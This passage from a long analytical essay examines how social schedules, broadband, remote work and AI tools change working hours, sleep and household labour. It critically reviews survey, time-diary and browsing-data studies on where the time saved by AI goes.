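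Among people who watched less than half an hour of television on the diary day, those in the middle of the country were 4.2 percentage points more likely to be asleep at 11 p.m. than those on the coasts. Among viewers, the gap was 6.6 points. Hamermesh and colleagues take the gap among non-viewers as evidence that people adjust to their neighbours' hours. It could also reflect a general difference between the regions, and some of these non-viewers surely watched television on other nights. Both gaps are well below the 10-point gap reported for the whole sample at the same hour, although an overall gap should normally fall between those of its two groups, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

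Clock changes provide a separate test of whether people follow others' schedules. Arizona, Hawaii and much of Indiana did not put their clocks forward in summer, so for half the year they fell an extra hour behind the rest of the country. Their television schedules did not move, and local life gave people there no reason to change their hours. Yet the share at work at 7:30 a.m. rose from 17.0 percent in the standard-time months to 25.2 percent in the daylight-saving months, while elsewhere it barely changed. The difference-in-differences estimate is 7.9 points. The result hardly changed when Hamermesh and colleagues compared only days with equal daylight.

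The 2006 paper gives this estimate a standard error of 1.4 points, which must be too small, because the seasonal change in Arizona, Hawaii and Indiana alone has a standard error of 2.7. Combining the errors of the two groups gives about 2.7 points. With this larger error, the shift in morning work is still clear and the matching fall in morning sleep is barely significant, but the evening results are not significant.

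In Australia, Queensland keeps standard time all year, while New South Wales and Victoria change their clocks. In diaries from 1992, when those two states moved their clocks forward, the share of Queenslanders asleep at 10:30 p.m. rose by 9.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4) relative to people there. The published version of the paper, *Cues for Timing and Coordination* (2008), adds that workers in industries with national markets respond most to time zones, as one would expect if they coordinate their schedules with distant colleagues and customers.

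### Broadband and work without closing time

In 2003, some people still ended an evening of television by going to bed after the news. The internet offers something to do at any hour. *Broadband Internet, Digital Temptations, and Sleep* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2017) estimates that a fast home connection reduced German adults' sleep by 25 minutes on a working day.

People who buy broadband may differ from people who don't, so the estimate uses differences in the old telephone network that affected who could easily get it. German broadband (DSL) ran over the existing copper lines and became much more expensive for homes more than 4,200 metres from their telephone exchange. Engineers had chosen the sites of the exchanges long before anyone wanted broadband. Parts of East Germany had received an advanced optical network in the early 1990s that later proved incompatible with DSL. Billari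 and colleagues used these obstacles as instrumental variables, comparing people according to how easily their homes could be connected. Their data cover 24,680 adults aged 18 to 59, surveyed in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

The sleep loss was about 70 minutes among people aged 18 to 30, and there was no significant effect at weekends. As with electric light, people who stayed up later could probably make up the sleep only on days off. German time diaries show the same pattern. People who were using a computer or smartphone at 11 p.m. slept about half an hour less than others. Such associations were weaker or disappeared among people who did not have to get up for work or for school-age children.

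The 25-minute estimate is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from almost zero to about 50 minutes, and respondents reported their sleep only in whole hours. Homes far from an exchange are also more likely to be rural, and people in the countryside may sleep longer for other reasons. The result holds after adjusting for differences between 96 German regions, but each region contains both towns and villages. The estimate also applies only to households whose connection depended on the old network. The weekday pattern makes some loss of sleep plausible, particularly for young adults, but 70 minutes seems high.

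The same connections let office workers work from home, which saves the commute but removes a boundary between work and the evening. Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2023), in *Time Savings When Working from Home*, surveyed workers in 27 countries and found that a day at home saved an average of 72 minutes of commuting. Workers said they spent about 40 percent of that time on their jobs, 34 percent on leisure and 11 percent on caring for others. That is nearly half an hour of extra work per day at home, though people may not remember accurately how they spent the time.

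Email and calendar records can show more directly when people work. DeFilippis, Impink and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborating During Coronavirus*, studied about three million people before and after the first pandemic lockdowns. The time between a person's first and last email or meeting of the day grew by 48.5 minutes, and people sent more email after business hours. A longer span doesn't necessarily mean more work, since someone who stops at 3 p.m. to collect a child and answers messages at 9 p.m. may work the same number of hours. Many schools were closed at the time, so these figures may overstate how much remote work stretches the working day in ordinary conditions.

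### Why one person cannot easily opt out

Hamermesh and colleagues offer a simple model of how people end up keeping the same hours. A worker chooses between an early and a late shift. Let a be the gain from working early when distant customers or colleagues do, b the gain from working when the neighbours work, and c the worker's own preference for the late shift. The net benefit of choosing the early shift is

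a + b − c if the neighbours work early, and

a − b − c if they work late.

With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2, the early shift is worth 2 if the neighbours work early and −4 if they work late, so the worker does best by copying them. If everyone has these values, the whole town can settle on early or late hours, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. Since c is larger than a, they would all prefer the late shift if they could agree on it. Distant schedules can also affect people who have no distant contacts. For example, a waiter who has no business with New York gets up early if call-centre staff want breakfast before an early shift.

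A factory owner sets the hours, and a worker who ignores them loses the job. A broadcaster has no such power, and a viewer who goes to bed early misses only the programme and the next day's talk about it. When people are always connected, often nobody sets the hours. An employee who answers a message at 9 p.m. may do so because the time is convenient, but if enough colleagues do the same, anyone who waits until morning misses the discussion.

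One person who leaves a common schedule bears the full loss of b, while a law, an employer or a network can move everyone at once. Unless one of them does so, a schedule can long outlast the reason for it. Recorded programmes had ended the need for live repeat performances by the middle of the twentieth century, but in 2003 people in Chicago were still watching prime time an hour earlier by the clock than people in New York.

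## Where the working time saved by AI goes

When AI speeds up a task, the worker seldom gets to go home that much earlier. Instructing the AI and checking its output use up part of the saving, and the rest can go to extra work, to breaks or to a shorter day. Compared with the same day without AI,

S = C + N + B + R,

where S is the time saved on existing tasks, C is the time spent instructing the AI and checking what it produces, N is extra work, B is extra idle time on the job, and R is the fall in hours worked. The equation holds by definition, since every minute saved has to go somewhere. It is useful because different studies measure different parts of it.

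In an invented example, an accountant who normally works eight hours saves three hours on her usual tasks. She spends one hour checking the AI's figures and one on new tasks, takes an extra half-hour of breaks, and leaves half an hour early:

3 = 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5.

Her time diary shows seven and a half hours of work instead of eight, if she counts her breaks as part of the working day. A researcher with only the diary would see one-sixth of the time AI saved her.

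The last term can also be negative. If her new tasks take three hours instead of one, she saves as much time as before but leaves an hour and a half late. Workers can therefore be right that AI saves them hours even when diaries correctly show longer workdays. The extra work is a rebound effect, like the extra laundry people did once they had washing machines.

### What workers say they save

In March 2026, 55 percent of American workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*. About 70 percent of them had used it in the past week. The bureau asked these users how many more hours their work would have taken without AI.

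| Time saved in the past week | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Less than an hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI took extra time | 3% |

The typical recent user therefore saved one to two hours. A careful answer to this question already accounts for the time spent checking AI output, because a worker without AI would have none to check. The accountant should answer two hours for the day, not three. But if AI also sped up her new tasks, she might add the time they would have taken by hand, and so count a saving on work she would not otherwise have done.

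Europeans report larger savings. The European Central Bank (ECB) surveys people in 11 euro-area countries, and the share of workers who use AI on the job rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. The median user saves three hours a week, or 7.7 percent of median working time, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*. Since 48.8 percent of workers both use AI and save time with it, the ECB's economists put the saving across the economy at about

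0.488 × 7.7 ≈ 3.8 percent

of working hours. That calculation treats the median as if it were an average. A small group of users reports very large savings, which would pull the average above the median, so the answers probably imply a higher total.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI saves some workers in the United States much more time than others. The survey, run at Northeastern University in the summer of 2026, covered 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Only 9 percent saved eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of the hours saved. Savings were also more common among people with more education. At least an hour a week was saved by 59 percent of workers with a graduate degree, compared with 20 percent of high school graduates.

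These results are hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's survey, in which about 6 percent of all workers saved more than four hours in the past week. Lazer and colleagues found that a larger share saved at least twice as much. They asked a few months later, and about AI use in general instead of one particular week, which may explain some of the gap. They also recruited their sample online without random selection. They weighted it to match the population's age, education and other characteristics, but people who answer online surveys may still be keener on AI than others with the same characteristics.

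If a few people save most of the time, population averages will barely change. Suppose 9 percent of workers save eight hours a week and work that much less, while nobody else saves any time. Average working time then falls by 43 minutes a week, or about six minutes a day, even though those workers have each gained a full day off a week.

Savings also depend heavily on the task. Frequent users, whom Gallup defines as employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week, say they spend less time searching and writing. Most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). In the ECB survey, writing and gathering information are among the most common uses of AI but save much less time than coding. People who use AI to write or debug code report saving almost eight hours a week,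 but only about 8 percent of workers do this.

All these figures are workers' own estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, so they are little help in estimating N, B or R. To find out whether people work less, researchers have to measure working hours directly or ask people what they did with the time they saved.

### Longer hours in American time diaries

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, looked for changes in working hours. They used American Time Use Survey diaries from 2004 to 2023, covering 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, and left out the technology sector. The diaries don't record AI use, so the researchers compared occupations by AI exposure, a score for the extent to which AI could do an occupation's tasks, whether or not workers use it.

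Their main test is a difference-in-differences around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by exposure to generative AI, then compared the change in weekly work between 2022 and 2023 in more and less exposed occupations. Each step up the ranking added 0.075 hours. People at the 75th percentile therefore gained

50 × 0.075 = 3.75 hours

of work a week relative to people at the 25th, and lost 3.85 hours of leisure. That is about half an hour more work a day, in a sample that averaged 35.2 hours a week. The increase appeared only in occupations where people had not already been working very long hours.

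In a second test covering all twenty years, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to score how closely about 9,000 highly cited AI patents matched each occupation's task descriptions. The same move from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. Much of that could reflect permanent differences between occupations, since managers, for example, may always have worked longer than barbers. Controlling for these differences with occupation fixed effects reduced the estimate to 1.15 hours.

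People cut back almost entirely on leisure away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling. Time spent on television and computers for fun hardly changed. But the definition of leisure here is broad and includes any time beyond seven hours a day that people spend on sleep, meals and personal care.

Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for the longer hours. First, AI may make an hour of work more productive, which gives both workers and employers a reason to add hours. In support of this, hours and wages were both higher in occupations whose tasks AI mostly complements. Second, AI makes it easier to monitor employees, which would reduce idle time. Third, employers or customers may take the gains where workers have little bargaining power. The increase in hours was larger where a few employers dominated local hiring, and where firms faced strong competition. In the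 accounting identity, all three explanations make N larger or B smaller, which leaves less for R.

The obvious objection is that exposure isn't use. Many people in highly exposed occupations had never opened ChatGPT in 2023, and a rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose AI use was 25 percentage points more common at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th. If AI changed the hours only of people who used it, each of them would have had to work

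3.75 / 0.25 = 15 hours

more a week. Some non-users may also have worked longer to keep up with colleagues. Even so, an effect of this size within a year of ChatGPT's release seems unlikely, and some other change in office work is probably part of the estimate.

The pandemic is one possible explanation. Among the more exposed occupations, exposure is higher in jobs that are easier to do from home, and many employers were still changing their remote-work rules in 2022 and 2023. Jiang and colleagues adjust for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year, but this doesn't account for changes that affected an insurance company's analysts and not its security guards.

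The same problem weakens their evidence on monitoring. Among jobs that people could do remotely, hours rose more after the pandemic began in those more exposed to AI monitoring tools. But jobs that are easy to monitor may also involve the most email and online meetings, and lockdowns lengthened the working day for people who relied on these, with or without AI.

The twenty-year estimate is less dramatic and easier to believe, but it mostly concerns older technology. The early patents cover technologies such as handwriting recognition and text autocomplete. Since the diaries stop in 2023, neither test shows how AI agents affect working hours.

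### Free time on the job in Korea

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) reached a different result by asking workers directly. In May and June 2025, they surveyed 5,512 Korean workers, chosen and weighted to represent the country's workforce. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation, then said how AI had changed the time each task took per week. They also reported their total hours at work and how many of those hours they spent working, excluding breaks and idle time.

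Among people who had used AI for work in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8 percent. These users made up 37.4 percent of workers, so the saving across the whole workforce was 1.4 percent. About half of users saved almost no time, and some needed more time, which Suh and Oh attribute to learning, writing prompts and coordinating with others. The average user got about 70 percent of their total saving from a single task.

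Suh and Oh conclude that workers use the time AI saves them mainly for leisure on the job. The share of work time that AI users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100, and found almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and the change in output.

This conclusion is less well supported than it sounds. In a 40-hour week, the 1.3 percentage points of leisure on the job come to about half an hour. The 3.8 percent cut in active work comes to about an hour and a half if people are active for all 40 hours, and slightly less if they are not. Leisure on the job would then account for somewhat over a third of the saving. The rest may have gone to shorter days or to tasks the survey did not ask about.

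Output could also have changed even though the correlation was near zero. If everyone had raised their output by about 10 percent, however much time they saved, the correlation would still be close to zero. Errors in people's estimates would push it towards zero too. Among users, 36 percent reported that their output had fallen, and many of them said they were not yet used to the tools.

Workers seem to value the time AI saves them. Among users whose output changed by the same amount, those who saved 10 percentage points more of their working time reported a rise in job satisfaction about 0.4 points larger, on a scale from −5 to 5. This is consistent with workers using some of the saved time to make their day easier, which neither output statistics nor time diaries would show.

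The Korean and American results conflict less than they appear to. Suh and Oh asked how long particular tasks took, which leaves out new tasks that people took on because of AI. The diaries used by Jiang and colleagues include those tasks but can't show whether the old ones got quicker. The two studies also cover different countries and years, and Suh and Oh compare people's present work with what they remember, while Jiang and colleagues compare occupations. AI may reduce the time each task takes in both countries, and American workers or their employers may fill more of the saved time with work.

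### Extra tasks and rising expectations

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), in Harvard Business Review, gives the most detailed picture of how people use the time AI saves. It reports on a field study at an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, Ranganathan and Ye observed work there two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed about forty people in engineering, product, design and operations.

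They found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day. Often nobody had asked them to, according to a passage quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026). Another passage, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in a post named after the article, describes people writing code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, running several agents in parallel, or returning to long-postponed tasks because AI could do them in the background. They did this partly because they felt they had a "partner" to help with their workload.

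A tool can save time on every task and still lengthen the working day. A task that would have taken six hours stays on the to-do list for months. Once AI cuts it to one hour, it seems worth doing, and the worker adds an hour to an already full day. The worker may be glad to have it done, and the company gets something it would otherwise have gone without, but the extra hour of work replaces an hour of something else.

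The study covers a single technology company, where people are probably more enthusiastic about AI than elsewhere. Its interviews and observation don't show how many hours AI added. It is better evidence of how work expands than of how often or how much it does.

Employers also raise their demands. Among American workers who say that almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66 percent told Lazer and colleagues that their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. Widespread use may lead managers to expect more, or demanding managers may push everyone to use AI. Either way, a worker whose colleagues all produce more will find it hard to use the saved time for longer breaks.

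Two companies that sell workplace software have asked about the time AI saves. Hubstaff, which makes time-tracking tools, commissioned a poll of 1,068 Americans in full-time computer-based jobs. Of those who used AI, 46 percent said they were expected to handle more since they started using it, and 26 percent put saved time into additional tasks (EconoTimes, *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, 2026). Research by Zoom found that people got back about 30 minutes a day and used it for errands and exercise in the middle of the working day (Royle, *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*, 2026). Both findings can be true of different people, or of the same person on different days.

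### Why AI users' longer days prove little

ActivTrak sells software that records what employees do on their work computers, so it can measure hours without relying on employees' memories. In 2026 it published several results that seem to contradict each other.

ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), released in March, covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The average working day shortened by 2 percent, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44. ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), released in October, covers 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September. AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on the group, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026).

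ActivTrak also compared AI users with non-users in the March data and found a difference of only eight minutes a day (ForkLog, *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption*). ActivTrak's mid-year update, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), compared moderate users with the small group who used AI most deeply.

| Published in 2026 | Comparison | Difference in the working day |
|---|---|---|
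| March | All employees, later against earlier | 9 minutes shorter |
| March | AI users against non-users | 8 minutes longer |
| Mid-year | Deepest AI users against moderate users | 19 minutes shorter |
| October | AI users against non-users | 48 to 90 minutes longer |

Only the first row describes a change over time. The other three compare different people at the same time, so they have the same weakness as comparisons of homes with and without appliances. Researchers call it selection. For any two such groups,

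gap between users and non-users = effect of AI on users + gap that would have existed anyway.

The second term can be large enough to hide the first. Suppose that only the half of a company's employees who already worked long days adopt AI, and that it shortens their day by 20 minutes.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who adopt AI | 9 h 00 min | 8 h 40 min |
| Employees who don't | 7 h 30 min | 7 h 30 min |
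| All employees | 8 h 15 min | 8 h 05 min |

At this company, AI users now work 70 minutes longer than non-users, even though AI has shortened their days and the company's average day has fallen by ten minutes. ActivTrak's March and October headlines could both be true here. Both could also be true if AI lengthened users' days while something else shortened everyone's, so the fall in the average doesn't show that AI saves time.

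Some evidence points to selection. In the Korean survey, after adjusting for occupation, education and income, people who worked ten more hours a week were 2.3 percentage points more likely to use AI, and more motivated workers were about 6 points more likely. The link with hours is too weak to produce a 90-minute gap by itself, but differences between types of job may matter more. Using a Gallup survey, Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to already hold good-quality jobs.

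The software may add to the gap. It records digital activity, so someone who spends the morning with clients and starts using a computer at 11 a.m. can appear to have a short day. People who work at a screen all day have more use for AI and also leave a more complete record.

In the October figures, heavy AI users don't appear to have the longest working days, as they probably would if AI itself lengthened the day. They did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users, but it made up a similar share of their day, at 32.3 percent against 31.9 percent. If those percentages are shares of the whole day, the figures are consistent with an average of about 8.4 hours for heavy users, at the bottom of the range for AI users. The mid-year update also found that the deepest users had shorter days than moderate ones. Both comparisons are subject to selection effects, but neither suggests that more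 AI use means longer hours.

ActivTrak followed 10,584 people for 180 days before and after they began using AI, so permanent differences between people can't explain the changes it found. Time in every category of work software rose, by between 27 and 346 percent, and time on email roughly doubled. These increases can't apply to the whole day, because an eight-hour day would then be more than two hours longer, and the March data show no increase near that size. The categories may have covered only a small part of the day, or the percentages may be averages over individuals, which a few people with very low starting values can inflate. People may also start using AI when they get a new project or a bigger job, so their work might have increased anyway. A similar group who had not yet adopted AI would have shown how much it would have increased.

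The reports are more informative about fragmentation, though the same cautions apply. In the October data, heavy users switched between applications 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 for non-users, and their uninterrupted stretches of work averaged 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 for light users. People whose AI was built into their main software switched less often than those who used it in a browser, so some of the interruption may come from how companies install AI and could fall as the tools improve. The March report put the average focused session at 13 minutes, so ActivTrak must have changed its definition or its sample. The two sets of figures therefore can't be combined to show a trend.

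### Supervising agents in the evening

There is very little data on people supervising AI agents in the evening or at night. None of the surveys above covered it, and the American diary data end too early to show it. In the October data, heavy AI users did more after-hours work than non-users, but it made up almost the same share of their day. Tech Times UK doesn't separate agents from chatbots.

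ActivTrak found in March that weekend work had risen by more than 40 percent, and that people who worked on Saturdays started at 7:11 a.m. instead of 8:35. But these figures cover all employees, whether or not they use AI. Ranganathan and Ye saw people running agents in the background and working in more hours of the day, but didn't measure how much one caused the other. The other evidence is anecdotal. A writer for the online publication Every, for example, describes trying to sleep at around 1 a.m., then jumping out of bed to type another message to an AI.

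Agents could reduce evening work or add to it. An agent that can finish a report overnight lets its user stop work at 5 p.m. without feeling guilty. But agents also get stuck. Suppose an agent starts a six-hour job at 5 p.m. and stops at 6 with a question. If the user answers at 9 the next morning, the result arrives at 2 p.m. If the user spends five minutes answering at 9 that evening, the result is ready before work begins the next day.

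Checking on an AI agent takes little time compared with what the user gains, and the gain grows as agents take on longer jobs. A user who spends five minutes checking each evening adds only 25 minutes to a five-day working week. That increase would be hard to detect in average working hours, but easier to see in the number of evenings that include any work.

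## AI in household management and care

Much of the work of running a home is handling information, which chatbots and AI agents can already do. They can turn a school's emails into a list of dates, plan a week of dinners, compare insurance policies or draft a letter to a doctor. They can't do physical work, such as bathing a child or unloading a dishwasher. Most household tasks involve both kinds of work, so software usually takes over part of a task and a person or a robot has to do the rest.

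The table below divides six tasks in this way. The forecasts come from *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023), for which 65 AI experts estimated how much AI could reduce the time people spend on each task within ten years.

| | Ten-year forecast | Work for software | Work for a robot or a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 59% | Writing the list, ordering | Delivering, putting away |
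| Cooking | 46% | Choosing meals, adapting recipes | Chopping, cooking, serving |
| Laundry | 43% | Almost none | Sorting, loading, folding |
| Teaching a child | 40% | Explaining, marking exercises | Keeping the child motivated |
| Caring for an adult | 35% | Tracking medication, writing to doctors | Washing, lifting, keeping company |
| Physical childcare | 21% | Almost none | Feeding, bathing, dressing |

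The experts worked in Britain and Japan and answered between September 2020 and June 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Each answered alone, then saw the group's results and some written reasons, and could revise their answers. On average, they expected AI to be able to replace 44 percent of the time spent on housework and 28 percent of the time spent on care. Individual experts' averages across all tasks ranged from 9 percent for the most pessimistic to 72 percent for the most optimistic.

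The figure for care is low partly because it reflects what parents would accept. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked only about technical feasibility, but most of the written reasons for doubting that AI could take over care were about matters such as privacy, child development and social approval. None of the forecast's 17 tasks covered the mental load of planning and managing the household, which companies now market AI assistants for.

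As of late 2026, few households own a robot that does more than clean floors or mow a lawn. Companies have started selling humanoid robots for general chores, but these have sometimes relied on human help. When 1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it offered remote human operators to guide the machine through chores it had not learned. That arrangement saves the household time by moving the work to a paid stranger, as commercial laundries once did. There don't seem to be good figures yet on how much time such robots save in ordinary homes.

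### Home browsing before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on how AI changes behaviour at home comes from web browsing records. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses data from Comscore, a company that rewards households for letting it record the websites they visit on their home computers. The data cover more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, and the main analysis uses 42,886 of them.

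Directly comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without ChatGPT causing the extra time. The researchers therefore predicted each household's adoption of ChatGPT from its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used a language model to list the five main activities on each of about 160,000 websites and classify which of those activities ChatGPT could help with. A household's AI exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites with at least four such activities, including Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed.

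Exposure is an instrumental variable, as the slope of the land was in the South African electricity study. The method assumes that, among households of similar income, age and region with broadly similar browsing, exposure affected later changes in browsing only by making people more likely to use ChatGPT. The researchers compared each household's 2024 browsing with its 2022 browsing.

Households one standard deviation higher in exposure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more than other households', while their time on productive sites did not change. Productive sites include those for searching, shopping, studying and finding a job, as well as ChatGPT itself. Dividing the effect of exposure on leisure browsing (in logarithms) by its effect on adoption gives the effect of adoption:

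0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5.

The exact estimate is 1.51, which means adopters spent e^1.51 ≈ 4.5 times as long on leisure sites as they would have without ChatGPT. The intervals below follow from the published t-statistics.

| Browsing on home computers | Time with ChatGPT, relative to time without | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 3.5 times | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure sites | 4.5 times | 1.1 to 19 |
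| Productive sites | 1.0 times | 0.4 to 2.8 |

Leisure browsing probably increased, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The finding that productive browsing did not change is also weak, since the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of more than half to nearly a tripling. The evidence is clearer that browsing shifted toward leisure sites, whose share of browsing time rose by about 31 percentage points.

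A 4.5-fold increase is hard to believe. Comscore's data leave out phones, and the study counts only ChatGPT, so exposure may have increased AI use by more than the 2.5 points recorded. If the true figure were 5 points, the logarithmic estimate would halve and leisure browsing would only about double. Exposed households also probably included many students, whose browsing would have changed anyway as they finished school. There was no significant difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, which is reassuring, but one year is a short period for comparing trends.

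Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks quicker and that people spent the saved time on leisure. People seem to use it mainly for productive tasks. In the half-hours when a household used ChatGPT, productive sites took up 80 percent of its browsing time, 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used it. Many of these sites were for schoolwork.

The second half of the conclusion doesn't follow as easily. If people spent as much time on productive sites as before, the time for extra leisure browsing must have come from something outside the main estimates, such as television, phone use, sleep or chores. ChatGPT may have shortened some of those chores, but the study can't show whether it did.

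The researchers filled this gap with a model. They used rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how each kind of browsing normally grows with the total. When total browsing rises by 10 percent, productive browsing rises by about 9 percent and leisure browsing by about 14 percent. By that standard, productive browsing should have nearly tripled alongside leisure browsing. It didn't, and in their model the researchers attribute the difference to an estimated efficiency gain of 76 to 176 percent.

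But this is a scaled figure. It equals (1 + δ)^(1−η) − 1, where δ is the actual gain in efficiency and η describes how quickly extra productive browsing loses its value. In the researchers' preferred case η is about 0.838, so even the low end implies

1 + δ = 1.76^(1/0.162) ≈ 33.

For the model to produce the estimated rise in leisure browsing, households would have to get 33 times as much done per minute across all their productive browsing. ChatGPT may achieve that for a single question that once took half an hour of searching, but not on average. Either the estimate is much too large or the model doesn't describe these households well.

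The data also identify each computer but not who is using it. A mother might finish the school forms sooner while her son spends longer playing games, and the record would look the same as if she had gained the free time herself. The data stop in 2024, so they show the effects of chatbots, not agents.

### Can an assistant take over the mental load?

Mothers still do most of the day-to-day work of raising children, even in couples where both partners have full-time jobs. Pew Research Center's *For Working Parents, the Boundary Between Work and Family Is Often Blurred* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 52 percent of parents in such couples said the mother did more and 10 percent said the father did. Fathers were much more likely than mothers to say they shared the work equally. *Beyond Time* (2025), which questioned both partners in 415 couples with young children, likewise found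 that partners differ in how fully they recognise the mental load and in how much of it they carry.

Daminger's research breaks the thinking behind household work into anticipating a need, identifying the options, deciding, and monitoring the result. Chatbots are good at finding options and can help with decisions, but anticipating and monitoring are harder to hand over. The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum’s second brain?* (2026) describes a five-year-old in Kansas who couldn't borrow a library book because he hadn't returned his last one. His parents hadn't realised that the due day changed every week, following a printed schedule he had brought home. An assistant could have sent reminders, but only after someone had noticed the schedule and entered it.

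Altman and Humberd (2023) argue in *The gendered division of household labor and emerging technologies* that AI could reduce the mental load and narrow the gap between women and men, partly by affecting household members who don't use it themselves. Lurie Children's *AI and Parenting* survey of 1,004 American parents in April 2026 found that 81 percent had used AI for parenting tasks. Two-thirds of parents said AI had reduced their mental load, and the average reported saving was 58 minutes a week.

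That is about eight minutes a day, based on parents' own guesses. Half of them also said they always double-check AI parenting advice before following it, and it isn't clear whether they subtracted the time this takes.

Cooper (2026), in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, doubts that AI will free women from this work, partly because Cowan found that appliances raised standards, and AI assistants are arriving when expectations of mothers are already very high. Cooper also notes that, more recently, women have often taken the lead in their families' online communication and supervised their children's use of media, and that constant connection has left many feeling that they are never off the clock. The thinking that is hardest to delegate also tends to fall to women. The New Yorker's *The A.I. Gender Gap Meets the Parenting Gender Gap* (2026) cites a survey of more than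 2,000 American parents that introduced the term "gendered cognitive stickiness" for this tendency. The term describes how, in couples of a woman and a man, anticipating and monitoring what the household needs often falls to the woman by reflex.

Managing an assistant takes thought too. Daminger, in *labor and love*, writes that she could give one rules for her calendar, such as no meetings before 11 a.m., but she makes exceptions for colleagues abroad and likes to run when the rain stops. Keeping the assistant up to date on all this would replace one kind of mental work with another, and the work would grow as a family delegated more. Rowlands (2026), in *The Mom Who Runs a Household With a Staff of AI Agents*, recommends a magazine profile of Jesse Genet, a mother who runs her home with five agents.

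Research on children's education partly supports the sceptics. According to *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026), commercial AI is good at marking homework and finding answers, while mothers do most of the planning, monitoring and calming down. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of AI tools for families, found that the tools generate material that parents then have to judge. The review concludes that this redistributes tasks but hasn't been shown to reduce the family's total workload. It also warns that making the work visible can shift more of it onto whoever already does most.

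The history of appliances leaves open whether the time AI saves at home will last. Housewives' hours of housework stayed flat until 1965 but then fell, so rising standards can delay a saving without permanently cancelling it. Parents may be right that AI saves them time in 2026, but that saving may shrink if schools and other parents come to expect more.

### Five Croatian mothers and ChatGPT

The most direct test so far is a small study, *Invisible Household Labour and Digital Solutions*, in which Klasnić, Dremel and colleagues asked five employed mothers in Croatia to use ChatGPT every day for two weeks in early 2025 to help organise their households. All were highly educated and lived with a partner. In interviews afterwards, they generally said that ChatGPT saved time and made daily planning easier, but none reported that her partner had taken on more of the mental work.

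Some participants did see how AI might change who does the housework. One joked that men could now ask ChatGPT how to start the washing machine instead of asking their wives. If mothers do some tasks only because they are the ones who know how, an assistant that can explain those tasks removes that reason, but it doesn't make anyone else in the family take them on.

The trial was unlikely to detect a shift between partners, because the men took no part in it and two weeks is a short time to change a family's habits. It also had no comparison group. Before the trial, the researchers surveyed 369 employed mothers, mostly urban and highly educated, recruited through Facebook and WhatsApp. Of these, 46 percent named a lighter mental burden as an advantage of using AI at home, and 53 percent worried about privacy. Mothers who found digital tools helpful for family tasks were slightly more satisfied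 with their work-life balance, but the correlation was only 0.156, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in satisfaction. Even that may be because people with calmer lives have more time to set up the tools.

Klasnić and colleagues conclude that AI helps women cope with an unequal division of work without changing it, and may even reinforce it. But a woman can gain time even if her partner does no more than before. In a hypothetical couple, the mother plans for four hours a week and the father for one. If an assistant halves the time for both, she still does 80 percent of the planning, but the gap between them shrinks from three hours to an hour and a half. If the assistant takes over only his jobs, such as comparing insurance policies and booking repairs, and she checks the results, his hour disappears and her load grows. A survey that measured only the total time saved would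 show a gain in both cases.

### Who uses AI at home

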